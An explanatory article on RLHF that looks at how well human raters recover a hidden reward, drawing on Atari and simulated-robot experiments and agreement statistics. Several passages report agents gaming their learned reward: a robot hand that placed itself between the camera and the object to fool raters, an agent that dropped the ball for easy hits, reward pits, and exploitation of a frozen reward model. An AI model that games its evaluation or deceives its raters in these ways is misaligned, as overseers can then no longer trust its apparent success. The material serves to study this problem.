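# How well human raters recover an objective they are not shown

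## What does it mean for a labeler to stand in for an objective?

In reinforcement learning, an AI system (the agent) acts in an environment, receives a number called the reward after each step, and gradually shifts toward behavior that earns more reward. Someone has to write the rule that produces those numbers. In a video game, the rule can often just be the score. For much of what people want from a machine, nobody knows how to write the rule, so designers show people samples of the system's behavior, ask which sample is better, and train the system on the answers. This method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), became a central way to train chatbots.

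Raters, or labelers, judge on behalf of someone else, whose objective they never see in full. They usually work from a short description of the task. It matters how closely their choices match the ordering that the objective would give, because where the two differ, the system learns something other than what its designer wanted.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, gave the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. Its reward would have to be a function of sensor readings, and simple attempts at such a function often produce behavior that scores well but isn't what people wanted. Demonstrating the task doesn't solve the problem when the robot has many joints and a body unlike a human one. People can still recognize a good result. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning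 from Human Feedback*, add that a reward for success alone may come too rarely for an agent to learn from. Designers then also reward progress, which they call reward shaping, but this gives the agent new ways to score without doing the task.

### From the objective to the behavior

The intended objective is what the designer wants, whether or not anyone has written it down, and part of it can be lost at each step between the designer and the agent. The designer condenses the objective into a task description. The rater reads the description, forms an idea of what counts as good, and uses that idea to label one of two samples as better. A reward model trained on many such labels predicts which of two samples people would prefer, and the agent trains on the reward model's scores.

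Descriptions of an objective leave things out. For the "walker", a simulated two-legged robot, Christiano and colleagues told their contractors to favor the clip in which the robot's center moved further right, and to break near-ties by how high the center was. The guidance didn't mention gait. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) called the choice of instructions "a second layer of arbitrary choice", on top of the choice of whom to hire.

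Raters who aren't shown the objective rely on their own beliefs to fill in what is missing. In a human study, *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) found that people's beliefs about an agent's capabilities significantly affect which behavior they prefer, and that simple interventions can change those beliefs. Two people with the same instructions may therefore judge a robot lurching forward differently if one expects it to recover and the other expects it to fall.

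Errors can also arise when raters turn their judgments into labels. Raters get tired or hurry, especially when an employer pays them per example, and sometimes the clip does not show what matters. Casper and colleagues describe a robotic hand that researchers wanted to grasp an object in three dimensions. The raters saw flat images, and the hand learned to move into their line of sight to the object instead of toward the object, because the two looked the same. Christiano and colleagues removed the penalty for large joint torques from their simulated robots' rewards for a similar reason. Torque is not visible on video, so if they had kept the penalty, raters' labels would have differed from the reward because of a quantity the raters could not see.

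The reward model adds its own errors. It learns what people approved of, which can differ from what was good, and it must extrapolate from the labeled clips to all the others. Different reward functions can also fit the same labels equally well. Training pushes the agent toward whatever the reward model scores highest, including behavior that the model overrates, so an error that has little effect on a random sample of clips can become serious once the agent has been trained to exploit it.

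### Pairwise comparison and the Bradley-Terry formula

Raters are usually asked to make pairwise comparisons, in which they watch two short clips of recorded behavior and pick the better one. In the experiments of Christiano and colleagues, the clips lasted one to two seconds, and contractors took three to five seconds on average to answer. They could also press "tie" or "can't tell". The researchers preferred comparisons to scores because people found it much easier to compare clips consistently than to score them consistently.

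To turn choices into a reward, researchers generally use a model that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{\exp\left(\sum_t \hat r(s_t^A, a_t^A)\right)}{\exp\left(\sum_t \hat r(s_t^A, a_t^A)\right) + \exp\left(\sum_t \hat r(s_t^B, a_t^B)\right)}$$

Here $P(A \succ B)$ is the probability that a rater prefers clip A to clip B. The situation at step $t$ of a clip is $s_t$, the agent's action at that step is $a_t$, and the superscript marks the clip. The reward model's estimate for that step is $\hat r$, $\sum_t$ adds the estimates over the clip, and $\exp$ is the exponential function. Training adjusts $\hat r$ until the predicted probabilities fit the recorded choices as well as possible. A tie counts as half a vote for each clip, while Christiano and colleagues discarded the "can't tell" answers.

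The probability that the rater chooses the clip with the higher sum depends only on the difference between the two sums. It is 50% when the difference is 0, about 73% when it is 1, and about 95% when it is 3. Adding the same constant to every step of two equally long clips doesn't change this difference, so labels can reveal an ordering and relative gaps but no absolute level. Some researchers multiply the sums by a "rationality coefficient", usually written $\beta$. At $\beta = 0$ the simulated rater chooses at random, and as $\beta$ grows, the probability of choosing the higher sum approaches certainty.

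In this model, raters make mistakes mostly on close calls. Real people also make mistakes on easy ones, so Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that a rater answers at random, which caps the predicted probability at 95% however much better one option is. Both versions allow for careless mistakes, but not for a rater who misunderstands the task and carefully answers the wrong question.

### Hiding a known reward

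Designers hire raters because they could not write a formula for what they want, so in real use there is no formula to check the raters' judgments against. To test raters, researchers pick tasks that already have a formula, such as a game score or a simulated robot's forward speed, and hide it from the raters. They treat that formula as the true reward, though it may itself miss what the designer wanted. Christiano and colleagues, whose 2017 experiment made this arrangement standard, also hid the reward from the agent. They blacked out the score on the screens of Atari games because the agent could otherwise have read the reward there.

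Alongside the human raters, researchers usually run a synthetic labeler, a program that computes the true reward of both clips and picks the one with the higher total. It costs almost nothing to run, and it helps show where performance is lost. Synthetic labels contain no errors from misread instructions or lapses of attention, so if an agent trained on them does worse than one trained directly on the true reward, the shortfall must come from the limited information in the labels, the reward model or the training. Any further shortfall with human labels comes from the raters, the clips or the instructions. This split is only rough because, as *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2024) points out, the agents diverge after the first round of labels, and the human and the program then judge different clips.

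Because a perfect labeler doesn't represent people well, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) built flawed versions in *B-Pref*. One follows the Bradley-Terry probabilities instead of always choosing the higher total, and another gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. Others declare a tie when the totals are close, or skip pairs in which neither clip shows much of the desired behavior. A short-sighted version discounts earlier moments by a factor of 0.9 per step, so an event ten steps before the end of a clip counts about a third as much as one at the end. Training methods that worked fairly well on correct labels often did poorly with the labelers that could answer wrongly.

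Human labelers differ from programs in more than noise. *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (2022) lists two other differences. Programs can supply exact totals, while people prefer to give rankings or rough grades, and people have limited time, which restricts how much of the data they can label. Metcalf and colleagues noticed that in their first round of labeling, the program never declared a tie, while the human crowd often did.

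### How researchers score the raters

Label agreement is the share of comparisons in which a rater's choice matches the ordering given by the true reward, or by the designer where no formula exists. The figure depends on how ties are counted. Suppose a rater judges ten pairs, getting six right and two wrong and calling the other two ties. Counting ties as misses gives 60% agreement, dropping them gives 75%, and giving them half credit gives 70%.

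Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, labeled pairs of clips of a simulated robot arm opening a drawer. The clips in each pair were in random order, and the true reward was hidden. In one set of 300 pairs, 18% were labeled ties, and the labels matched the true ranking in 97.6% of the rest.

| Treatment of ties | Ten-pair example | Drawer labels of Bakshi and Bose |
|---|---|---|
| Count as misses | 60% | 80% |
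| Leave out | 75% | 97.6% |
| Half credit | 70% | 89% |

All three ways of scoring ties are valid. Agreement on decided pairs measures how reliable a rater is when willing to commit, but it inflates the score of anyone who presses "tie" whenever a pair is hard. Half credit matches how the Bradley-Terry training step uses a tie. A rater who flips a coin on every pair scores about 50% under either of these two methods, so 50% is the baseline. An agreement figure is hard to interpret without its tie rule and tie rate.

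Ties can also occur in the true reward, as when neither of two game clips contains a point. Deutsch, Foster and Freitag (2023), in *Ties Matter*, studied this problem in machine translation, where researchers check automatic quality scores against expert ratings. For one language pair, 53% of the experts' comparisons were ties. The paper gives a small example with six translations, four of which the experts rated equal. One scoring method reproduced all the ties but reversed one pair, making one error in fifteen comparisons. Another gave different scores to the four equal translations, making six errors. Several standard statistics still gave the second method a perfect 1.0 and the first 0.78, because they ignored pairs that the experts had tied. Deutsch and colleagues recommend giving methods credit for ties that match the experts' ties.

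Rank correlation measures agreement when raters give scores instead of choices. It runs from −1 for a reversed order to 1 for an identical one. One version, Kendall's tau, equals twice the pairwise accuracy minus one when there are no ties, as *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics* (2024) shows, so 75% agreement gives a tau of 0.5. Another version, Spearman's rho, correlates the ranks themselves. Both ignore how far apart the scores are. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.83 between people's ratings of task completion and benchmark scores, over 214 clips from 17 tasks, but the ratings were off by about 0.23 on average on a scale from 0 to 1. Agreement was highest on simple tasks that raters could judge by eye and lower where they had to estimate quantities such as velocity.

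Inter-rater agreement leaves the true reward out altogether and asks how often raters match one another. Its common measure, Fleiss' kappa, corrects for luck:

$$\kappa = \frac{\bar P - \bar P_e}{1 - \bar P_e}$$

$\bar P$ is how often two raters of the same item agree, and $\bar P_e$ is how often we would expect them to agree if everyone answered at random but used each option as often as people actually did. If raters choose "left" and "right" equally often, chance agreement is 50%, so raters who match 75% of the time have a kappa of 0.5. A kappa of 1 means the raters are unanimous on every item, though they may all be wrong.

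Metcalf and colleagues had 50 people label each pair while a simulated robot learned to stand, walk or run. Kappa rose from about 0.1 in the first round to 0.45 in the last, but agents trained on human labels went from doing better than those trained on synthetic labels at the start to doing worse at the end.

That comparison relies on the last measure, true return, which is the total true reward a trained system collects. To measure it, researchers train an agent on the learned reward, let it act, and add up what it would have earned under the hidden formula. Kaufmann and colleagues call this the rollout method. Researchers often divide the result by the return of an agent trained on the true reward. In Metcalf and colleagues' standing task, this ratio was 0.61 for human labels and 0.96 for synthetic ones after the final round of labels.

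True return depends on every step from the labels to the robot's actions, so it can be low even when the labels are good. Using a score learned from the drawer labels in the table, a robot opened the drawer in all 20 runs when it searched gently for high-scoring actions, but in none of 20 when Bakshi and Bose made it search harder against the same score. Bakshi and Bose did the labeling themselves and knew the task thoroughly, so misread instructions can hardly explain the failure.

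### Random and systematic error

A label agreement of 70% can describe two very different situations. In one, each rater makes occasional errors, independently of the others. If five such raters are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right about 84% of the time. With nine raters this rises to 90%, and with 25 it rises to 98%. The eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet showed in his jury theorem that if voters are independent and each is more often right than wrong, the majority's reliability approaches certainty as the number of voters grows.

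Suppose the task description misleads every rater in the same way, and the misreading reverses the correct answer on 20% of pairs. Perfectly attentive raters will be right on 80% of pairs, however many there are. If they also slip at random 30% of the time, a single rater is right on 62% of pairs, a majority of five on 70%, and larger majorities approach 80% without passing it. On the misread pairs, raters are right only when they slip, so adding raters lowers accuracy, from 30% for one rater to 16% for a majority of five. Error in a consistent direction that raters share is called systematic error.

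Raters who work separately can still make the same errors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that voters who never influence one another can err together because they share evidence, concepts and circumstances. Raters share a task description and watch the same clip from the same camera angle. Kaufmann and colleagues add that many people share habits of judgment, such as giving too much weight to the beginning and end of an experience, or answering differently when a question is reworded.

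Much RLHF practice treats disagreement as noise around a stable preference and assumes that enough labels will average the noise out. But *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) hypothesizes that labels also shift with the rater's state, and notes that preference datasets usually contain no direct measure of it. A misreading that raters share is even harder to spot from the labels alone, because it makes them agree more and so raises kappa. Checking the reward model against further labels from the same people does not expose it either. Bakshi and Bose, who tuned their planner with 100 ranked pairs, acknowledge that this check cannot detect a bias that the reward model shares with the person who ranks the pairs.

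## What did the first experiments with hidden rewards find?

Before 2017, researchers had trained agents from human judgments, but mostly on small tasks, and with some methods the agent learned only while a person was giving it feedback. Such methods were impractical for Atari games, which can take an agent thousands of hours of play to learn. Christiano and colleagues set out to teach an agent such tasks without showing it the reward, using human judgments on less than 1% of its behavior.

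### Eight robots and seven games

The experiments used eight simulated robot tasks, such as running, swimming and balancing a pole, and seven Atari games. The raters were mostly contractors who didn't know the training method. They took a few seconds per answer and spent between 30 minutes and five hours on a task. The researchers estimated that 5,000 labels cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, not much more than the $25 of computing time needed to train the agent.

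Each robot learned from 700 human labels. For comparison, the researchers trained other agents on 350, 700 or 1,400 labels from a synthetic labeler, and a third group on the true reward. They judged all the agents by true return.

With 700 labels, the method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on all eight tasks. Human labels were usually only slightly less effective than synthetic ones. Depending on the task, people had to label between the same number of pairs and twice as many to teach the agent as much. On the Ant, a four-legged robot, human labels did clearly better than synthetic ones.

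The games were harder, and each agent got 5,500 human labels. On most games, these agents did about as well as agents trained on the same number of synthetic labels, or slightly worse. They often did about as well as agents trained on 40% fewer synthetic labels. Christiano and colleagues suggest that human labels may have done worse because raters made errors, different contractors labeled the same run inconsistently, or contractors worked at an uneven pace, so that too many labels covered similar moments of play. The experiment could not show which of these explanations was right.

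Human labels did unusually well in Enduro, a racing game, where they beat both synthetic labels and training on the true score. They did worst in Qbert, a game about hopping around a pyramid to change the color of its blocks, where the agent never learned to clear the first level. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017), DeepMind's announcement of the work, reported superhuman results on Enduro but said the system "failed to work at all" in a couple of games like Qbert and Breakout.

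The results with synthetic labels help explain these two failures. In Qbert, synthetic labels eventually brought the agent close to the level of ordinary reinforcement learning, so the problem lay with the human labels. Christiano and colleagues suspect that short clips of Qbert are confusing and hard to judge. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break a wall of blocks, the agent never caught up with ordinary reinforcement learning even with synthetic labels, so the human raters can't be the only cause.

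True return is an imperfect measure of the labels, though. With 1,400 synthetic labels, the robots did slightly better than with the true reward from which the program had computed those labels. Christiano and colleagues thought the learned reward might be better shaped, because it also gives credit to behavior that usually comes just before a high reward. A peer reviewer for the machine learning conference NIPS (2017) found this unsatisfying, arguing that labels derived from parts of the true reward should do strictly worse than the reward itself, and asked for a more rigorous analysis. Since labels that contain no information beyond the true reward can sometimes train a better agent than the true reward does, a high score with human labels doesn't prove that the raters understood the task better than the person who wrote the reward.

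The results for individual tasks also rest on little data. Each human result comes from a single training run, while the synthetic results are averages of five runs for the robots and three for the games. Training on learned rewards varied more from run to run than ordinary reinforcement learning, so some of the gap between "half as efficient" and "equally efficient" may be due to chance. One of the researchers labeled two of the robot tasks, Reacher and Cheetah, for lack of time. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, a contractor did not follow the labeling schedule and the agent's progress was irregular.

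The researchers also did the labeling for the paper's best-known demonstration, in which Hopper learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons. The backflips had no true reward to check against, and the raters had set the goal themselves. An independent reproduction on GitHub, *learning from human preferences*, used human labels to teach an agent to keep level with other cars in Enduro, as the original researchers had, but used synthetic labels for Pong.

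### What the contractors knew

The contractors never saw a reward formula, but their instructions for the robots nearly stated one. For both Hopper and the walker, they were told to judge movement to the right first and use height to break ties. For Hopper, they were also told that moving left was worse than not moving. Swimmer and Cheetah had to move right as fast as possible. The true rewards were simple functions of distances, positions and velocities, so a contractor who followed the instructions was applying most of the formula by eye.

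The guide for Reacher, a robot arm that has to bring a green dot close to a red one, even taught contractors that being near for part of a clip and then far is worse than staying at an intermediate distance throughout. A penalty on squared distance gives the same ordering. If the dots are 0 units apart for half the clip and 2 units apart for the other half, the average squared distance is 2, compared with 1 if they stay 1 unit apart.

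The researchers also adapted the tasks to what raters could see. Besides removing the torque penalty, they added thick white lines to make depth easier to judge in the grasping task, where the robot hand had fooled raters, according to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017).

On the Ant, the instructions probably explain why people beat the program. Contractors had to prioritize standing upright, then the height of the robot's center, and use speed only to break ties. The true reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but Christiano and colleagues found this simple bonus less useful. The contractors applied a better-shaped objective than the formula because the researchers had given them one. The result is evidence that a robot can learn well from raters who follow written priorities, but it provides little evidence about whether raters would have discovered those priorities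 themselves.

For Atari, the researchers told contractors to play each game for five minutes before labeling, because short clips often don't make clear what a game is about. A guide then listed good and bad events. In Qbert, it was good to change the color of as many blocks as possible and "very bad" to jump off the side or run into enemies. In Enduro, the player should pass as many cars as possible and not get passed. The guide gave no point values, so contractors knew which events counted but not how many recolored blocks would make up for a death. They needed to know this only when comparing two clips meant weighing one kind of event against another.

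Contractors also had to judge only what they saw happen, ignoring how many lives the agent had left or which level it had reached. They were told to treat a clip as average play if the agent was already dead at the start, and as "definitely bad" if they saw the agent die. A contractor who followed these rules would be judging something close to the partial return, the sum of true reward inside the clip. Another NIPS reviewer suspected that people judge something more like an agent's future prospects. That concern is about what raters compare as well as what they know.

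The agent had less information than the raters. The researchers blanked out the score, Enduro's speedometer and BeamRider's count of enemy ships. They also hid the end of each attempt from the agent, because restarting the simulation whenever a robot fell over would have revealed that falling is bad.

The experiment therefore hid mainly the reward formula from the contractors. On the robot tasks, they had the goal, the order of priorities and a rule for close calls. On the games, they had a list of events and some experience playing them. These conditions made the 2017 experiment a favorable test of human raters, since a designer who relies on human judgments in practice has no formula to paraphrase. OpenAI warned in its account of the work that the method is only as good as the evaluator's intuition about which behaviors look correct.

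### Separating mistakes from different goals

*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018), by several of the same researchers, looked more closely at why human labels did worse. It used nine games, six of them from the 2017 experiment. In the three new games, Hero, Private Eye and Montezuma's Revenge, an agent must explore for a long time before it earns any points. The researchers first trained the agent to imitate recordings of an expert game tester. It then learned from up to 6,800 comparisons of clips about 1.7 seconds long, which would take a person roughly nine hours to label.

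Contractors with no experience of reinforcement learning provided the labels in the human runs. As in 2017, they were told to judge only the outcome visible in the clip. In most games, agents trained on their labels did about as well as agents trained on synthetic labels. They did better only in Beamrider, a space shooting game, and clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. Each human result again came from one run, compared with three for the synthetic labeler.

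Ibarz and colleagues distinguished four ways in which an agent can end up with a low score:

- The reward model fails to fit the labels.
- The agent fails to maximize the learned reward.
- Raters mislabel pairs, choosing a clip that they would not have chosen on reflection.
- Raters label correctly by their own lights, but their idea of good play differs from the game's score.

To tell these apart, the researchers let trained agents play and plotted the learned reward against the true reward over stretches of 25 and 1,000 steps. If the two rewards differ only in scale and starting point, all the dots fall on a straight line. With synthetic labels, the plots for most games were reasonably close to a line, which ruled out a poor fit as the main explanation. Where only the reward model trained on human labels departed from the true reward, the cause had to be mislabeling or the raters' different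 idea of good play.

The researchers made the synthetic labeler give wrong answers at various rates to estimate the effect of mislabeling. They estimated the contractors' error rate at 5% to 10%. Errors at that rate made little difference in most games but seriously hurt performance in Montezuma's Revenge, probably because points are so rare there that few labels carry any information.

Both experiments assumed that 10% of answers are random. Half of those would be right by luck, so the assumed error rate is 5% on pairs where one clip is plainly better. The contractors' error rates ranged from about that level to about twice it, although the Bradley-Terry formula also allows for some errors on close pairs. The assumed rate can be far too low for other tasks. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) reports that human labels contradicted the true reward on 60% and 55% of pairs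 in two sets of recordings of a simulated robot hand.

One weakness of the test with injected errors is that the program made its mistakes at random, while some of the raters' mistakes may have been systematic. Ibarz and colleagues also do not explain how they distinguished mistakes from considered judgments that contradicted the score. If they counted every contradiction as a mistake, the 5% to 10% includes some labels that the raters would have defended.

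Some contradictions hardly matter. In Qbert, the synthetic labels captured whether the agent had covered one tile or two in a short clip, but the human labels did not. Over 1,000 steps the difference became negligible, and both learned rewards followed the score well. In Enduro, points build up continuously with the car's speed, so the program could rate one of two nearly identical clips higher because of a single point. The reward model failed to reproduce many of these choices, but it learned that crashes lower the score, and the agent played well. A reviewer for NIPS (2018) had asked whether a labeler that can tell a reward of 23 from one of 24 is a reasonable stand-in for a person. Low agreement on such pairs would make raters look worse than they are.

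### Punishing death and rewarding hits

In three games, the raters' idea of good play differed from the score by enough to change what the agent learned.

In Montezuma's Revenge, the player moves through rooms full of traps. Dying doesn't lower the score, but the human raters penalized deaths in their labels. Their preference was sensible, and it matched the 2017 guides, which described getting shot or running into enemies as "very bad". But the player scores only after a long and dangerous trip, so penalizing every death teaches the agent not to set out. The agent became passive, since a character that stays put rarely gets killed. Mislabeling also contributed to the poor result in this game, so the raters' goal doesn't fully explain it.

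In Pong and Breakout, the raters prioritized hitting the ball over scoring points. This was a reasonable rule of thumb, since a player can't score in either game without hitting the ball, and a clip of under two seconds often contains no point. But the agent was trained on this rule, and it found cases where more hits did not mean more points. The learned reward sometimes made it worthwhile to drop the ball, because the restart offered an easy hit.

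The instructions may have contributed to the raters' emphasis on paddle hits. In the 2017 guide for contractors, the instructions for Breakout were to "hit the ball with the paddle, break the colored blocks", in that order, although only the blocks earn points. If the 2018 contractors used the same guide, they were following instructions in Breakout. The Pong guide covered only getting the ball past the opponent's paddle and keeping it from passing one's own, so the emphasis on hits there looks like the raters' own addition. More human labels improved the Pong agent considerably, even though the raters' priorities differed from the score.

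These are systematic errors if the raters are judged against the score, and more labels from people with the same idea would reinforce them. The score may not be the right standard, though, since a designer might well prefer an agent that tries to stay alive.

### When credit for progress helps

Dropping the ball for an easy hit shows how reward shaping, or giving credit for progress, can fail, but the same habit produced the best results from human raters in these experiments. In Enduro, an agent that presses buttons at random rarely overtakes a car, so the 2017 agent learned little from the score or from labels based on it. Human raters tended to reward any progress toward passing cars, which gave the agent something to improve before it had ever passed one. Getting closer to other cars leads naturally to overtaking them, so the agent that pursued progress also scored.

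Human raters did better than synthetic labels in Enduro because they made up for the learning algorithm's poor exploration. Christiano and colleagues had used A3C, which scored 0 with 5,500 synthetic labels. When Ibarz and colleagues switched to DQN, synthetic labels brought the score to 1,600 without any demonstrations. Ibarz and colleagues think that shaping by the raters probably also explains why human labels did better than synthetic labels in Beamrider.

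The researchers had expected reward shaping to help most in games that demand long exploration. The labels show that the raters tried to provide it by preferring clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in particular directions. But these labels created what the paper calls "reward pits", in which the agent repeated the same fruitless behavior.

A simple example shows how a pit forms. Suppose a rater wants an agent to reach a door, and gives it one point for every step closer and nothing for a step back. An agent that takes three steps forward and three back earns three points and is where it started, so it can do this forever. If each step back costs a point, the round trip earns nothing and the trap disappears. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out the general rule. Extra reward is safe if it has the form

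$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $s$ is the agent's situation before a step and $s'$ the situation after it. The "potential" $\Phi$ is a number that expresses how promising a situation is, for instance because the door is near, and $\gamma$ is the factor by which the agent discounts later rewards. When $\gamma$ is 1, the extra reward is just the gain in potential, and around any loop the gains and losses cancel. Extra reward of this form never changes which behavior is best. Ng and colleagues traced some well-known "bugs" in shaping to extra rewards that lack it.

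To follow this rule, raters would have to take back credit for lost progress as reliably as they give it for progress made, which people generally don't do. In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015) asked 39 people to train virtual dogs to walk along a path to a house without stepping into the garden. The participants rated one move at a time on a scale from a mild shock to a few treats, which the researchers coded from −1 to 1. The researchers added up the ratings along a loop that led up the path, back through the garden and to the starting point. The total was positive for 36 of the 39 people, with an average of 1.2. A dog that only maximized treats would have kept walking in circles and never entered the house.

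People gave such feedback because they meant it as a comment on each action. "Good dog" meant that the step was right, and they didn't expect the dog to collect praise for its own sake. Of the 39 participants, 17 rewarded the dog for being on the path even when it was walking away from the door, and only one gave feedback that would have suited a pure reward maximizer. In a second experiment, 37 people trained a single dog over eight simulated days, so they could reduce the praise as the dog improved. On the last day, 24 of them still gave the dog a net reward when it walked the loop.

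MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, found that people's feedback on an action depended on the learner's earlier behavior. Their participants also trained a virtual dog, which behaved badly, acceptably or well in the first two rounds. In the third round, every dog took the acceptable route. On a scale from −50 to 50, participants gave its first step an average of 9.8 if the dog had behaved badly before, but −18.3 if it had behaved acceptably and −10.8 if it had behaved well. No fixed reward for that step can reproduce these ratings, because participants praised or scolded the same action depending on whether the dog had improved.

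The people in the dog experiments gave rewards directly, while the Atari raters compared clips. Comparison removes some of the problem because raters can judge each clip against another, and the instruction to ignore how the agent got into its situation discourages grading on improvement. Loops are still possible, because if raters consistently prefer clips in which the agent approaches a ladder, the reward model learns to reward approaching ladders, and the agent can step back and approach again.

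Continued labeling can close many loopholes. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their labels at the start of training, the Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and played endless volleys. When Ibarz and colleagues froze a reward model from a successful run and trained a new agent on it, the predicted reward in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye rose sharply while the game score collapsed. They saw persistent exploitation only with frozen models, because raters who are still labeling can mark down the strange behavior. However, continued labeling did not fix the reward pits that the contractors' labels had created. One likely reason is that the contractors judged each 1.7-second clip on its own, and in a clip that short, an agent approaching something for the fiftieth time looks the same as one approaching it for the first time.

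### Later labels for the same games

In 2018, human labels did about as well as synthetic ones on Qbert when the agent could start from an expert's demonstrations, so the game was less of an obstacle than the 2017 result suggested. For *Uni-RLHF*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) had crowd workers compare 2,000 pairs of clips for each of five games, four of them from the 2017 set. The agents learned from existing recordings of play, and the figures are average game scores over three training runs.

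| Game | Trained on true reward | Synthetic labels | Crowd labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 78.2 | 62.4 | 64.5 |
| Breakout | 79.9 | 3.0 | 33.5 |
| Enduro | 196.9 | 189.5 | 191.5 |
| Pong | 14.5 | 18.5 | 18.6 |
| Qbert | 11,013 | 8,171 | 11,302 |

Agents trained on crowd labels outscored those trained on synthetic labels in every game. Yuan and colleagues suggest that people notice details of play that a simple sum of points misses. In Boxing, Enduro and Pong, though, the difference is much smaller than the variation between runs. Nearly all the advantage comes from Qbert and Breakout, the two games DeepMind had singled out as failures. In Breakout, the crowd-trained agent still scored less than half as much as the one trained on the true reward.

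The raters had more help than in 2017. Each worker saw five examples that the researchers had labeled and explained, and the researchers discarded labels from workers who did poorly on a set of pairs with expert answers. The recordings may also have helped, because in 2017 contractors spent their first 500 comparisons on an untrained agent moving at random, and it is hard to tell which of two stretches of random hopping around a pyramid is better play.

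## How often do raters agree with the true reward?

In the Atari and robot experiments of 2017 and 2018, researchers judged raters mainly by how well agents learned from their labels. Metcalf and colleagues at Apple also compared the label for each pair of clips with the true reward. Their 2,033 participants came from 46 countries and gave about 280,000 answers. Fifty people judged each pair, so one person's mistake rarely decided the label.

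### Three questions about the same clips

The robot was a simulated two-legged walker that had to learn to stand, walk or run. Participants read a description of the task, then picked the clip that was the better example of it, called the clips equal or answered "cannot tell". The researchers reused the 2017 instructions for walking and wrote similar ones for standing and running. They used the majority answer as the label and discarded a pair if most people answered "cannot tell".

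People labeled pairs of clips in ten rounds during the first 190,000 of 500,000 training steps. In each round, they compared 200 pairs, and the reward model learned from 100 of them. Before the first round, the robot moved at random and then explored without any information about the task, so it behaved the same way for all three tasks. In the first round, people therefore judged identical clips of mostly aimless movement, and only the question they were asked differed between tasks.

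In that round, the crowd's labels matched the true reward on 71% of pairs for standing, 75% for walking and 58% for running. These figures count every tie as a miss, because the synthetic labeler always chose a side. If the crowd had called one running pair in five equal, for example, the 58% would correspond to about 73% of the pairs on which the crowd made a choice. The share of ties was similar in all three tasks, so ties don't explain the differences between them.

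Metcalf and colleagues suggest that tasks that are easy for an agent to learn are also easy for people to judge. Running was the hardest task for the agent and had the lowest agreement, but standing was the easiest and had the second-highest agreement, after walking. Agreement on running was probably also low because an untrained robot does almost nothing that resembles running, so raters had to decide which of two stumbles came closer to it.

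Carelessness can't explain much of the disagreement, because a majority vote of 50 raters cancels most random errors. The remaining explanations are ties, errors that most raters shared, and pairs so close that the vote split almost evenly. Close votes must have been common, since inter-rater agreement was poor in this round, with a kappa of about 0.1.

### Why human labels did better at first

To test how useful the labels were for training, the researchers trained agents on them and compared the agents' true returns. The table shows each agent's return as a fraction of the return that an agent trained on the true reward collected over the same period.

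| Task | Label agreement, first round | After one round: human labels | After one round: synthetic labels | After the last round: human labels | After the last round: synthetic labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 71% | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| Walk | 75% | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Run | 58% | 1.01 | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

After one round, the agents trained on crowd labels outperformed those trained on synthetic labels on all three tasks, even though the synthetic labels followed the true reward perfectly. For running, the crowd had disagreed with the reward on 42% of pairs, but its labels still trained an agent as good as the one that saw the reward itself (a ratio of 1.01). This result is less impressive than it sounds because the agents had trained for only 20,000 steps since the labels came in, so both were still early in training.

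Metcalf and colleagues think that people did better because they declared ties. The Bradley-Terry formula shows how ties could help. Let $d$ be the reward model's total for clip A minus its total for clip B, so that the predicted probability of choosing A is $P = 1/(1+e^{-d})$. During training, the penalty for a poor prediction is

$$-\ln P \ \text{ if the label is A,} \qquad -\tfrac{1}{2}\ln P - \tfrac{1}{2}\ln(1-P) \ \text{ if the label is a tie.}$$

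When the label is A, the penalty keeps falling as $d$ grows, from 0.69 at $d = 0$ to 0.05 at $d = 3$. When the label is a tie, the penalty is lowest at $d = 0$, also at 0.69, and rises to 1.55 at $d = 3$. Minimizing the penalty therefore moves the two estimates apart after any choice, even a narrow one, and closer together after a tie.

The synthetic labeler gives the same label to a pair with totals of 4.01 and 4.00 as to a pair with totals of 9 and 1. When nearly all the clips show aimless movement, many of its labels reflect tiny differences, which the reward model may learn to exaggerate. People can avoid this problem by calling such clips equal. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers didn't test it by letting the synthetic labeler declare ties too, as one of the flawed labelers in B-Pref does.

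### Why human labels fell behind

Until the last round of labeling, agents trained on human labels and agents trained on synthetic labels performed about equally well. Averaged over the first 190,000 steps, their respective ratios were 0.59 and 0.60 for standing, 0.56 and 0.54 for walking, and 0.40 and 0.42 for running. After that round, the agents trained on synthetic labels performed better. The gap was largest for standing, where the agents trained on human labels hardly improved for the rest of the run.

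Metcalf and colleagues conclude that people struggle to compare clips once all of them come close to the target behavior. Two standing robots may look equally good to a person, but the program can still rank them by any difference in total reward. Such fine distinctions do harm when they separate one kind of flailing from another, but become useful when only small improvements remain.

This explanation fits walking best, since agreement between the crowd and the true reward fell in the last two rounds of that task. For standing and running, agreement rose slightly toward the end. On standing, people also declared fewer ties and agreed with one another more often as training went on. We would expect the opposite if they couldn't tell the clips apart. The standing results look more like systematic error, although the experiment did not identify a criterion that the raters shared.

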